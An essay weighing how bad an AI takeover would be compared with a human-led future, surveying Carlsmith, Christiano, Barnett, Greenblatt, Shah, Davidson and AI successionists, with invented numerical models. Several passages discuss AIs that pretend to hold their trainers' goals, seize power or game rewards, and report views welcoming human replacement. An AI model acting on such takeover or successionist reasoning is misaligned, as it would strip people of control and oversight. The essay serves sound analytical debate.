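Progress in alignment could therefore make things worse before it makes them better. In the following invented example, complete failure is worth −0.05, a near miss −1, and a human-led future 0.1.

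| | Complete failure | Near miss | People keep control | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 70% | 5% | 25% | −0.06 |
| After the research | 40% | 20% | 40% | −0.18 |

The research makes takeover less likely, yet the expected value of the future falls. Near misses now make up a third of takeovers instead of a fifteenth, with complete failures making up the rest, so A drops from about −0.11 to −0.37. The stakes, H − A, more than double, so eliminating the remaining risk of takeover becomes correspondingly more valuable. The result depends on near misses being both common and twenty times as bad as complete failure, which nobody has shown.

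Tomasik suggests that people worried about suffering could also try to make failures less harmful. An AI whose goal was to minimise something, such as cases of cancer, might try to shrink the universe, whereas most other AIs would try to enlarge it. On his numbers, such a goal would change the total for an indifferent AI from −210 to −60.

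## If AI values would be worthless, are most human values worthless too?

Many people who worry about takeover put A very close to 0. They think almost any goals other than ours would waste the universe, even if the AI was not cruel and did not destroy itself. The best-known argument for this is *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky 2009), which holds that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless detailed human values shape it. If the same reasoning applies to other people's values, it lowers H too.

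### One missing part

People care about many things at once, and Yudkowsky claims that losing any one of several of them would ruin the future. An AI that lacked our dislike of repetition might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. An AI that valued the feelings of discovery and love, but not real discoveries or real lovers, would have the feelings and skip the rest. An AI that valued discoveries but not consciousness would make them with nobody there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure this last case is possible.)

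Suppose an AI has the resources to create a million experiences. The best possible one scores 100 for enjoyment, and the next 999,999 score between 99 and 100, averaging about 99.5. An AI that counts only enjoyment will make a million copies of the best one, because the total is half a percent higher than for a million different experiences. If repeats add nothing, as someone who cares deeply about novelty might think, the copies are worth about a millionth as much as the different experiences would have been. Because the AI gives variety no weight, it will give up all of it for the smallest gain in what it does count. Similarly, if unconscious machinery could do a job with slightly less energy, an AI indifferent to consciousness would use it everywhere.

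Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not want novelty, even though trying new things is useful up to a point. Most possible maximisers would explore only as much as was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. He says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But such a civilisation will exist only if someone with power wants something like it, and an AI that wants paperclips has no reason to build it.

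### From a missing part to a small error

This may seem to imply that even a slight error in an AI's goals would be ruinous. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith reconstructs the argument for that view, which relies on what researchers call "extremal Goodhart". In familiar situations, two similar goals are best met by much the same things. A superintelligence can search a far wider range of possibilities, where the similarity may break down. If it does, whatever scores highest on the AI's goal will be no better for us than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth roughly nothing. Carlsmith adds that someone still needs to explain when and why the similarity would break down.

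*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves some results about this. In its model, researchers make sure that an AI's scores for possible states of the world are close to human scores, and the AI then optimises without limit. One example is an AI that controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People score the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The AI gives the first three the same scores but scores the crash at 1, so it will cause the crash even though it is right about three-quarters of the settings.

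If people consider no state perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrong score can pass an AI with catastrophic goals. Cross and colleagues prove that in a world that varies continuously, every test of this kind can fail, however small the error rate it allows. Their proof takes the human scores and adds a spike at the worst possible state, so thin that the test almost never samples it. They point out that this shows only that catastrophic goals can pass, and they don't estimate how often training would produce them. A goal with such a spike isn't very natural.

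How much harm a small difference in values could do depends on what "close" means. If the AI's scores were within 0.01 of the human scores for every possible state, it could overrate its favourite state by at most 0.01 and underrate ours by at most 0.01, so its favourite would be at most 0.02 worse than ours by human scores. The post *On the fragility of values* makes a similar point: an AI that maximised the right values plus a small extra goal would still make a good world, so the danger lies in how people first define the values. Cross's informal account, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* (2026), accepts that closeness everywhere would prevent the worst outcomes but doubts that anyone could guarantee it. Small differences are therefore ruinous when two minds agree about nearly every state but disagree wildly about a few, including one mind's favourite.

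### Carlsmith's objection

Nothing in the general argument is specific to AI, and Carlsmith applies it to people. Take one person, Ana. The objection can be set out in five steps:

1. If someone optimises the future hard enough for values slightly different from Ana's, the result will be almost worthless to her.
2. Other people's values differ from Ana's, at least slightly.
3. Reflection won't remove these differences.
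4. With superintelligent help, other people could optimise the future as hard as a misaligned AI could.
5. So a future that someone else optimised would be almost worthless to Ana, just as the AI's would be.

The second step is easy to support. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe that repeated its best experience forever, or with people living in machines that simulate a good life. These are close to Yudkowsky's examples of worthless futures. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, often think alike and read the same blogs. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would be content with an empty one. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share track through the city and then end up on opposite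 sides of the map.

For the third step, Carlsmith borrows Yudkowsky's and Soares's reasons for expecting AI values to go wrong. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals, so a mind that reflects on what it wants could settle on any of many consistent sets of goals. Soares expects early AIs to have many conflicting drives, and their final goals to depend on exactly how they resolve those conflicts. Both descriptions fit people rather well. Taken to the extreme, this reasoning implies that Ana could not trust even her future self, who might read a book or fall in love and want slightly different things from then on.

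If Ana accepts all five steps, her estimate of H falls to almost zero. Suppose one of eight billion people, chosen at random, will direct the future. H is then about one eight-billionth on her scale, the chance that she is chosen. If people instead divide the universe equally and value grows in proportion to resources, she gets the same figure. A may be lower still, but she has almost nothing to lose in the long run.

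Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, so he doesn't believe most human values are worthless. To answer the objection, anyone who puts A near 0 and H well above it needs to explain why the argument doesn't apply to human values, and then check whether the same explanation exempts AI values too.

### People have more in common

People have similar bodies, genes and brains, and their upbringings have much in common. Perhaps that is enough to make their values converge after reflection, in which case the third step fails. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and the earlier doubts about convergence apply to it. If it is true, H rises, and the effect on A depends on how many different starting points lead to the same values.

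In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith writes that if people converge, we should be very interested in what it would take for AIs to converge with them. He isn't sure that the personalities of current AI systems fall far outside the human range, and suggests that some may come closer to certain ideals of virtue than many people do. (He wrote this shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, which trains such systems.) If AIs start within that range, A rises with H and the gap closes. But A is an average over AIs that seize power against their makers' wishes. Such an AI is unusually likely to have misled people with a pleasant manner, so the manner of today's systems is weak evidence about A.

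Even if people's values don't converge, their differences might be less damaging than an AI's. Suppose the value of a future is v × h, where v is the share of resources that goes to variety and h is the share that goes to happiness. The best split is half and half, which gives a value of 0.25. Someone with a different emphasis, who ran the future to maximise v × h², would put a third of resources into variety and achieve a value of about 0.22, or 89% of the best. Someone who maximised v × h¹⁰ would still achieve a third of the best. An AI that ignored variety would put nothing into it, so the future would be worth 0.

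If people differ only in emphasis and AIs leave things out, H is 0.89 and A is 0. These assumptions are about as favourable to a large gap as any could be. The claim about people is the weak point, since some of Carlsmith's friends would leave variety out too. But even with a 40% chance that people like those friends control the future, H falls only to about 0.53. The gap therefore remains despite considerable human disagreement, provided that most of those in power care at least somewhat about everything essential.

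Yudkowsky now relies less on near misses. Carlsmith quotes him saying that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, doesn't make much use of the old fragility thesis because current methods are too crude to produce even a near miss. He expects AI goals that look partly right in training but whose ideal outcome is very different from anything we hoped for.

This version of the argument avoids most of the symmetry objection. If an AI's goals would be wildly different from ours, A can be near 0 even if small differences do little harm, so a low A implies nothing about people whose values differ slightly from ours. But a low A now depends on a prediction about how AI systems will turn out. Carlsmith agrees that AIs differ from people psychologically much more than people differ from one another, and finds it plausible that their motivations are strange. He also points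 out that they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty early in training. Most of the worrying behaviour he had seen by late 2025 served aims that people could recognise, such as finishing a task.

### People share power

The fourth step is to imagine one person optimising the whole future, and Carlsmith suspects that much of the trouble comes from this. Human societies have never depended on everyone wanting exactly the same things. They have laws, rival powers, and checks and balances, so people have rarely had to find out what their neighbours would do with unlimited power.

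If people go on sharing power, Ana's values have some influence on the outcome, and H rises. Several AIs sharing power after a takeover doesn't by itself raise A. Carlsmith imagines one AI maximising staples and another maximising thumbtacks, fighting and trading. That is more varied than a universe of paperclips, but not obviously better. For sharing power to help, some of it has to belong to agents who want something good. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith still sees no strong reason why a balance of power would help by itself, though he wonders whether there is one. Compromise therefore leaves a large gap between H and A, because people bargain for human values and misaligned AIs may not.

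How much it raises H depends on the terms. Cross and colleagues also study AIs that care about everything people care about but weigh it differently. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it could maximize meals and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Such an AI could settle on any outcome in which no good thing can increase without another decreasing, including whichever of those outcomes people like least. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* suggests that each "good thing" could be one person's values. A compromise with lopsided weights could then leave Ana with almost nothing she wants, even if no one's values could be satisfied further without someone else losing out.

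One commenter on *An even deeper atheism* thinks the worry proves too much, because it would also apply to population growth. Population growth adds people who don't share our values and reduces our share of power, but most of us aren't worse off for living among eight billion people instead of 800 million. The commenter would say the same about adding billions of AIs of roughly human ability, as long as they weren't warlike and didn't unite against us. This is a reasonable argument against fearing AIs that live alongside us, but it has little bearing on A, because those conditions exclude a takeover.

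People also treat many of their values as limits. Carlsmith observes that an honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action available. Bob and Sally may disagree about what honesty requires in some bizarre case, but someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation can often trust Bob too. A slightly wrong limit is probably less dangerous than a slightly wrong target. If powerful people keep such limits, H is higher. An AI with similar limits would be less likely to take over at all, so its limits would mostly lower the chance of a takeover and do less to raise A.

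Some minds also care how things turn out by other minds' standards. Carlsmith suggests that fragility might not apply to them, since even a dictator with odd tastes would leave something for everyone else if he cared in this way. If AIs had this kind of niceness, A would be higher. Carlsmith is unsure whether they would, because human niceness may have come from accidents of evolution that AI training won't repeat.

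### Noses and boredom

In the remaining reply, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) rejects the first step for everyone. Grace argues that "human values" are a region of possible values, since people would probably still differ after any amount of reflection. Even one person might reach different values depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose values fell inside this region would be no worse for Ana, on average, than a stranger in charge. Ana might still lose a lot if she had expected a small share of the future and valued only her own use of it, but Grace says she should then worry about more than AI.

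Grace also doubts that we can learn much about small errors from Yudkowsky's examples. Leaving boredom out of human values is like leaving the nose out of a face, an obvious mistake of the kind a child makes when drawing from memory. Machine-learning systems that learn from many photographs almost never produce a face without a nose. An AI that learned values from many examples might likewise get every value slightly wrong rather than leave one out. Grace can't describe a goal that is close enough to a human one that training might produce it, but that would be disastrous if an AI pursued it across the universe.

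The analogy is incomplete because a program that generates faces produces typical ones, whereas the fear is about an AI that searches for whatever scores highest. Carlsmith illustrates this distinction with a system that recognises ordinary photographs of cats very reliably. We can't infer from this which possible image it would rate as most catlike. Image classifiers also make mistakes on specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person. The thin spike in the proof by Cross and colleagues is an extreme version of the same problem. Grace's argument shows that AIs could learn our values well in ordinary cases, which is also where people agree.

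Grace makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its trainers want. Its real goals could be almost anything. This affects A because such an AI seems more likely to take over than one that has learned our values closely. Suppose H is 0.5, a takeover by an AI within the human region is also worth 0.5, and a takeover by a pretender is worth 0. If pretenders are half of the AIs that might take over but carry out 90% of the takeovers, A is 0.05 and the stakes are 0.45. So even if Grace is right about most AIs, the gap between H and A can stay large.

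Fragility matters less to someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering. As Carlsmith notes, such a view requires only that certain things be absent, and most arrangements of matter don't contain them. On this view, a universe of paperclips would be fairly good, apart from any suffering the AI caused while making them.

### Being unsure about fragility

Ana may not know which of these accounts is right. She can average over them, as in this invented example:

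| What is true | Ana's credence | H | A | Stakes (H − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small differences are ruinous, between people too | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People's differences do limited harm, and AIs' are ruinous | 40% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither people's differences nor AIs' do much harm | 30% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The middle row accounts for 0.2 of the 0.23 average. The first row adds nothing, because if everyone else would waste the future, it makes no difference to Ana who controls it. If she became more convinced that small differences are ruinous, and raised the first credence to 60% while shrinking the others in proportion, the average stakes would fall to about 0.13. So believing that value is fragile makes a takeover look worse only if the belief applies much more strongly to AIs than to other people.

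## Could a misaligned AI create a future worth having?

An AI with goals quite different from ours might still want something good, or might fill the universe with minds that enjoy their lives. The arguments for putting A near 0 mostly assume instead that an AI-led future has value only to the extent that the AI shares human values. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took seriously the possibility that an unaligned AI could create a valuable future in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He said that, if forced to guess, he would expect this possibility to recover about 25% of the expected value that people lose by building unaligned AI, though more thought could move the figure to 0 or above 90%. If H is 0.4 and A would otherwise be 0, recovering a quarter of the loss raises A to 0.1 and reduces the stakes from 0.4 to 0.3.

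### Deserving concern and ruling well

Christiano distinguishes between an AI being a moral patient, meaning that its suffering matters for its own sake, and an AI wanting good things, meaning that the world would go well if it got its way. For example, a tyrant can feel pain, which is a reason not to torture the tyrant but not a reason to want the tyrant in power. Christiano worries that compassionate people who argue for AI welfare will slip into arguing that we should be happy with whatever the AI chooses to do.

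He thinks that in the long run, what the AI wants matters far more than what it feels, because its wants determine what happens to all the other galaxies. Even if its favourite objects turned out to be conscious, he would expect little good experience, since nobody would be trying to produce it.

People who trust our AI descendants tend to think of them as children who will grow up to make strange art of their own. Christiano finds it just as realistic to think of them as companies, though he says neither comparison is remotely accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, or a distorted version of profit that no longer served anyone. The company is still a useful example because people already build powerful organisations to do useful work without asking whether they would want those organisations' goals to shape a galaxy.

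The two properties may be hard to tell apart once AI systems seem human. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems* describes an AI that could live the life of the podcaster Rob Wiblin, seeing his friends, presenting his show and appearing in every way to have his emotions and goals. Most people would find it hard to deny such a system moral concern. Christiano points out that developers will be able to optimise AI systems to attract sympathy, so a PepsiCo-like AI might seem more human than humans do, and anyone who objected to its rule would look like a monster. He also accepts that people could be terrible to AIs that do deserve concern.

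His test for a "good successor" is whether he would rather give the AI control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction leaves an empty universe, the AI's future has to be worth at least 90% as much as the one people would make with aligned AI. The minimum therefore depends on how much someone values the human future. Someone who values it at 0.8 would require 0.72 from a successor, while someone who values it at 0.1 would require only 0.09.

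### A civilisation raised in a simulation

Christiano's argument that some unaligned AIs would create a future worth having starts from the golden rule. He helps people who can do nothing for him largely because he would want their help if their positions were reversed, and he feels much the same about aliens. An unaligned AI might be in the same position relative to us as an alien civilisation, except that we got here first and can decide whether it ever exists.

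He imagines a deliberately impractical way of building an AI that is as much like an alien people as possible. We simulate an Earth and restart the simulation until evolution produces a civilisation. Shortly before its members reach our level of technology, we show them the real world and give them control of it. They would soon overtake us because they run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than we do. Ecological disaster could not destroy them, and they would find AI easier to align than we do, since it would not think much faster than they do.

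If every civilisation did this rather than accept a 10% risk of extinction, they would in effect swap homes. Ungenerous civilisations would undermine the swap by accepting a new world and keeping their old one, so we would first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to someone else, and release only those who would. If one civilisation in ten passed, the search would take ten times the resources. Christiano adds that we also have a selfish reason to take part, because we might be the simulated people under test, and making the offer could get us released.

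Commenters on the essay thought the test was harder than it looks. Each civilisation must judge whether the next would apply the same test, but it cannot simulate the next one in full, because a computer inside a simulation is always smaller than the computer running it. One commenter suggested that predicting aliens this well might be about as difficult as alignment. Another asked whether such a civilisation would count as unaligned, given that we would choose it for its decent values. It would be unaligned by Christiano's narrow definition, under which an aligned AI tries to do what its operators want, because a kind alien civilisation need not be trying to do that.

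We also risk counting the same intuition twice. If being generous to aliens benefits us because they may be deciding whether to be generous to us, then perhaps our sense that we ought to be generous reflects that bargain and isn't evidence that we value the aliens' goals. Christiano agrees that one explanation would partly replace the other.

The thought experiment does little to raise A, though it supports the modest claim that minds could be unaligned and still use the universe well. Christiano doubts that moral value depends on whether the simulated planets were 10% smaller than real ones, but training a neural network on text departs from our history much more than that. Also, a civilisation that was given the world after passing the test would not have taken it over.

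An AI might also bargain with civilisations too distant for signals to reach. This could work if each side can predict the other and gives some weight to the other's values, expecting the same in return. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might create happy minds here because it expects a distant civilisation that wants happy minds to make paperclips there. However, people who kept control might be able to strike such bargains too.

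### Barnett's case for parity

In a 2024 essay, the researcher Matthew Barnett made a broader argument that doesn't depend on simulations or reciprocity. Total utilitarians value wellbeing equally whoever has it, though they disagree about whether it consists of good experiences or satisfied preferences. Alignment changes whose preferences AI systems serve. If AIs are moral patients and would satisfy their own preferences without alignment, a total utilitarian has no obvious reason to prefer that they satisfy ours.

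The conclusion would fail if alignment made the future richer in conscious beings. Barnett considers two ways in which it might.

One argument for preferring aligned AIs is that they might be more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones. Barnett sees no reason to expect that, since both would probably start from the same training on human data. Even a civilisation of paperclip maximisers could take conscious satisfaction in paperclips. Wanting a luxury watch is no more worthy than wanting paperclips, but we still think it good for a person who wants a watch to be satisfied.

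Barnett also does not think consciousness is rare. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although our last common ancestor with them was a worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If octopuses are conscious, consciousness evolved more than once, in very different nervous systems. Many theories explain consciousness by the way a mind processes information, which a machine could copy. In global workspace theory, for example, consciousness arises when a mind makes information available to many of its parts at once. Barnett later argued in *A reflection on the posts I have written* (2025) that anyone who accepts such a theory should find it hard to be confident that minds as sophisticated as ours lack a rich inner life.

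The other possibility is that aligned AIs would be more likely to *create* conscious beings, because some humans want that. Barnett thinks this is the better argument but still a weak one. Few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, which they are doing less, people mostly create conscious creatures to use them, as they do with farm animals. They also want to preserve wild nature, even where a total utilitarian might prefer data centres full of happy minds. An AI that had learned moral concepts from human writing, but lacked the attachment to wilderness, might produce more wellbeing than we would.

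Barnett also expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves. Whether the AI workers who supplied them were conscious would then depend on whether conscious or unconscious workers were cheaper, and the outcome would be much the same after a takeover.

He concludes that alignment could be good or bad for a total utilitarian, and is plausibly about neutral. In the discussion that followed, he put the chance that it does harm on this view above 30%, and perhaps above 40%. He still supports alignment work because it protects people now alive. He calls human extinction a devastating tragedy, but claims it would not be one on a cosmic scale if AIs built a civilisation afterwards.

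### Minds made on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who works on preventing AI takeover, replied below the 2024 essay that Barnett was focusing on the wrong source of value, though he allowed that his job might bias him. Greenblatt expects nearly all the value in the future to come from someone trying to create it. A computer designed to run wonderful lives could hold vastly more wellbeing than the same computer managing a factory, even if the AI managing the factory were conscious. A commenter on *A reflection on the posts I have written* makes the same point about "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces wellbeing most efficiently. If anyone builds it, AIs that people design as tools will probably account for little of the future's wellbeing.

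Barnett answered that he had meant consumption more than labour, and that a utilitarian should value an intensely happy experience an AI gives itself for selfish reasons as much as the same experience given to somebody else out of kindness. Greenblatt did not accept that selfish spending would produce value on a scale comparable to creating it deliberately, or that AIs would spend this way. He argued that about ten billion humans enjoying themselves would use the universe's resources very inefficiently unless some of them wanted to make more minds. He also thinks current training is more likely to give AIs preferences about outcomes in the world than about their own experiences.

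Suppose, using invented numbers, that people would put 10% of their resources into creating minds with excellent lives and the rest into ordinary consumption, while AIs that had taken over would put in only 0.1% of theirs. Suppose also that each unit of resources spent on consumption yields one unit of value if the consumer is conscious, and none otherwise.

| Value per unit spent on creating good lives | Are the AIs conscious? | Human-led future | AI-led future |
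|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | No | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 100.9 | 2 |
| 1,000 | No | 100.9 | 1 |

If creating lives on purpose is no more efficient than consumption, as in the first two rows, the value of the AIs' future depends almost entirely on whether they are conscious. If it is a thousand times more efficient, their consciousness only doubles the value of their future, and the human-led future is at least fifty times better because people create more good lives. An AI without experiences could still produce a very good future if it wanted others to have them.

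Even if Greenblatt is right about efficiency, his argument also depends on people aiming at good lives more than AIs would. If AIs also devoted 10% of their resources to good lives, both futures would be worth about 100. If people devoted only 0.1%, both would be worth about 2, provided the AIs were conscious.

Greenblatt thinks some humans would devote a good deal of their wealth to altruism, since people who live for a very long time and have much wiser advisers may think harder about how to use it. Even if most people spent their wealth on status, altruists might still buy most of the computing power cheaply.

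He adds that selfishness and thoughtlessness could afflict humans and AIs equally, and that they therefore drop out of the comparison. Such flaws would leave the ratio of H to A unchanged but lower the stakes, which are H minus A. If H is 0.4 and A is 0.04, halving both keeps H at ten times A but cuts the stakes from 0.36 to 0.18.

Barnett asked why anyone should expect humans in particular to become generous through reflection. He doesn't believe in objective moral truths and has little faith in reflection. If Greenblatt is willing to leave the future to strangers who will reflect on their values, Barnett sees no reason besides species to refuse AIs that do the same. Greenblatt replied that he expects much of the future's value to be lost if other humans decide, but more if AIs do. He expects thoughtful people to move towards views like his own, whereas training may leave AIs with messy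 and very specific goals, and the AIs that matter here are the ones that have seized power.

### Would an AI care about anyone's happiness?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, offered a simple model in the same discussion. Suppose a million sets of values fit human moral concepts. Humanity holds 1,000 of them with equal influence, including Shah's, so his values receive a thousandth of the influence in a human-led future. An AI holds 1,000 sets drawn at random from the same million. Shah's set has a one in a thousand chance of being among them and would then receive a thousandth of the influence, so its expected share is one millionth. The number of sets the AI holds doesn't change this result, because a larger number makes Shah's more likely to be included but gives each set less influence.

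In the model, people are a thousand times better than AIs from Shah's point of view, but they still aren't good. If value is proportional to influence, H is 0.001 and the stakes are just under 0.001. Someone can therefore strongly prefer human control even when the long-run stakes are very small.

Barnett objected, much as Hanson does, that the same reasoning counts against our own descendants. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago, so it may not survive another 500. Shah accepted that value drift between generations is a worry, but he expects future humans' values to stay closer to his than an AI's would, because future humans will share much more of his background.

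Their deeper disagreement is about why anyone becomes a utilitarian. Barnett thinks that creating good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of mind could reach, just as different civilisations might build pyramids because a pyramid is a simple shape. If so, the small number of human utilitarians doesn't reflect anything special about humans, and AIs could easily exceed it. Shah thinks the explanation has to include humans' feelings of pleasure and pain and their empathy for one another, which are specific traits that a very different mind might lack.

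He gives a reason to suspect that AIs would lack the first. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pain may have evolved to make that possible. In ordinary AI training, a separate procedure measures the system's errors and adjusts it, and the system never receives the error score as something it could feel. Shah puts the chance that something like this is right at perhaps 20%, and calls the number very made-up. Barnett replies that AIs will at least need to model other minds' feelings to predict what those minds will do. That is a kind of empathy, but it doesn't require kindness, since a good torturer has it too.

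One objection is that AIs *might* be more utilitarian than people. This is true, but it doesn't settle much. Barnett treats the uncertainty as roughly symmetrical because nobody has good evidence about the goals AIs will have. Shah disagrees because a mind that differs from ours at random is more likely to lack a particular human trait than to have more of it. Shah's argument seems right for minds very unlike ours. How much it matters for AIs that have learned from human writing depends on whether learning about kindness tends to make a system kind, a question on which current models provide some evidence.

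### Two meanings of "unaligned"

Late in the exchange, the two men turned out to have different systems in mind. By "unaligned AI" Barnett meant an AI that doesn't share its users' exact preferences but has had the usual commercial training to be helpful and pleasant. He compared it to an employee, who doesn't want everything the employer wants but is docile and fits into the surrounding culture. Shah said that if Barnett meant this kind of system, he might well agree with him, and would call it fairly successful alignment.

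The difference is decisive for the long-run stakes because A covers only the futures that follow a takeover. Employees don't generally seize the company and disempower everyone outside it. Barnett says in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that he would be happy to bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as we do with human children. That would be sharing power by consent. His hopes for such AIs apply to A only if AIs that took power by force would have much the same character.

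His argument is also stronger for a population of AIs than for a single ruling AI. A commenter noticed that Barnett repeatedly refers to an AI "civilisation", whereas many people who fear takeover expect one system that plans and optimises, without joy, curiosity or friends. If they are right, there might be only one set of preferences to satisfy, and perhaps nobody to enjoy the result. A varied population of conscious AIs could have a great deal of wellbeing, though the same commenter worried that they might spend most of their time working, and that fear and stress could help them work.

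Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone knew how AIs will turn out. One reader of Barnett's later essay objected that if classical utilitarianism implies that killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings would be good, this is a reason to reject the theory. Another said that people care about many things besides experience, and can only look to themselves to work out what those things are. Barnett answered that "our values" hides the differences among humans, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see how arbitrary they sound. The substitution exposes a bias if the goal is wellbeing for anyone, but it is a weaker objection to someone who values friendship or discovery and predicts that AIs won't.

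### People who welcome AI successors

Others go beyond parity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) reports on a gathering of "AI successionists", who think that AIs could become our moral superiors and that it is therefore wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values. They would hand the world over to AIs even if humans went extinct as a result. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the gathering. The idea has been gaining ground among technologists for a decade. In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism". *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* (Landymore) reports that the author David A. Price calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics".

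Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), holds a milder version of this view. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he told an audience that humans should not see themselves as the final form of intelligence, and should welcome AI's achievements as an extension of their own civilisation.

If these hopes are correct, A could be higher than H. But the claim that AIs "could become our moral superiors" is about AIs that might exist, not the ones likely to take over. More intelligence would help an AI get what it wants, but Christiano sees no law by which it would also make the AI want better things.

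Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that because the risks of AI are painful to think about, people will be drawn to any ideology that recasts humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This is a reason to be cautious about such ideologies. It may explain why they spread, but it doesn't show that they are false, and beliefs that flatter humanity are presumably comforting too.

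People can oppose succession without thinking the AI's future would be worthless. *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. Its author objects out of loyalty to their own kind, and would not kill family members to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. This objection doesn't change A, but it is a reason to resist a takeover even if the AI's future would be as good as ours.

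## Is an AI that seizes power worse than a person who does?

A depends on the AIs that would seize power, and they may not be typical. A person who seized the world would be unusual too, and advanced AI could help them do it by replacing the soldiers and officials who might have refused to cooperate. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. He compares it with takeover by one person or a small group, not with a humanity that shares power, so someone can agree with him and still put H well above A.

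### Why AIs might be nicer

Davidson notes that people fall far short of their own moral standards. He found the AI systems of early 2025 humble, patient and kind by comparison, and thinks their training explains it. Evolution favored ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. Society punishes selfishness, but nobody can read minds or watch a person all day, so people still often benefit from selfishness that goes unnoticed. AI companies can watch everything a system does in training, read much of its reasoning, and repeatedly reward it for being helpful, harmless and honest.

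He doesn't think this makes AIs safe. Kind people seek power too, and once AIs are superhuman, their trainers may reward them for tricks that make their work look better than it is.

Good behaviour can also have causes other than good values. When *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* was posted to the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that big restaurant chains often treat customers better than small restaurants do, because the chains have more reputation to lose. AI companies have the same incentive to make their products polite. The commenter expects AIs to behave much as people do once they face the same temptations.

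### Selecting for bad values

An AI or person who seizes power will have worse values than average. Davidson illustrates this with two bell curves and a line marking how bad someone's values must be before they would seize power. His graph has no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

In a simple model, each person and each AI has a score for how well their values would serve the future. People's scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. AIs have a higher mean of 0.5, but their spread is 2 because we know much less about what future AIs will want. The 16% of people and 23% of AIs who score below −1 would seize power given the chance.

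For a normal curve with mean μ and spread σ, the average score below a cut-off c is

μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (c − μ)/σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. For people, z is −1 and the average is about −1.5. For AIs, z is −0.75 and the average is about −2.2, so the AIs, which previously had the better average, now have the worse one.

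The wide spread of AI values causes the reversal. If AIs' values varied no more than people's, the average AI below the line would score about −1.4, slightly better than the average person below it. Davidson doubts that AI values will be very strange. He thinks the world divides naturally into broad concepts that people and AIs both learn, so AIs will probably care about things we recognise.

One commenter objected that systems trained by reward often pick up goals their trainers never intended, such as detecting rulers in medical images instead of tumours. Another replied that this shows AIs may not want what we tell them to want, which is different from wanting something we couldn't describe. Detecting rulers, for instance, is a goal we can easily describe. The first commenter accepted this but expects the goals of more complex systems to be harder to describe, though they admitted they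 had no strong evidence for that.

### Selecting for weak restraint

Davidson then corrects his graph. He argues that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their restraint (their respect for law, property and other people's freedom) and only partly on their long-term goals. An agent that cares only about outcomes has a reason to take over even if it wants good outcomes. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that training had failed to make the AI accept human control, but only moderate evidence that it had failed to give the AI good values.

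To include this in the model, take the 16% of each group with the least restraint. They average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean for restraint. How bad their values are depends on how closely values and restraint go together. If the correlation is 0.8 in people and 0.3 in AIs, the average values are

- People: 0 − 0.8 × 1 × 1.525, or about −1.2
- AIs: 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 × 1.525, or about −0.4

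| | Everyone | Those with values below −1 | The 16% with least restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| AIs | 0.5 | −2.2 | −0.4 |

The AIs come out better again, but only because of the values assumed for two correlations that nobody has measured. If the correlation for people is 0.8, the AIs come out better only when theirs is below about 0.56. If the two correlations are equal, the AIs come out worse whenever both are above about 0.33.

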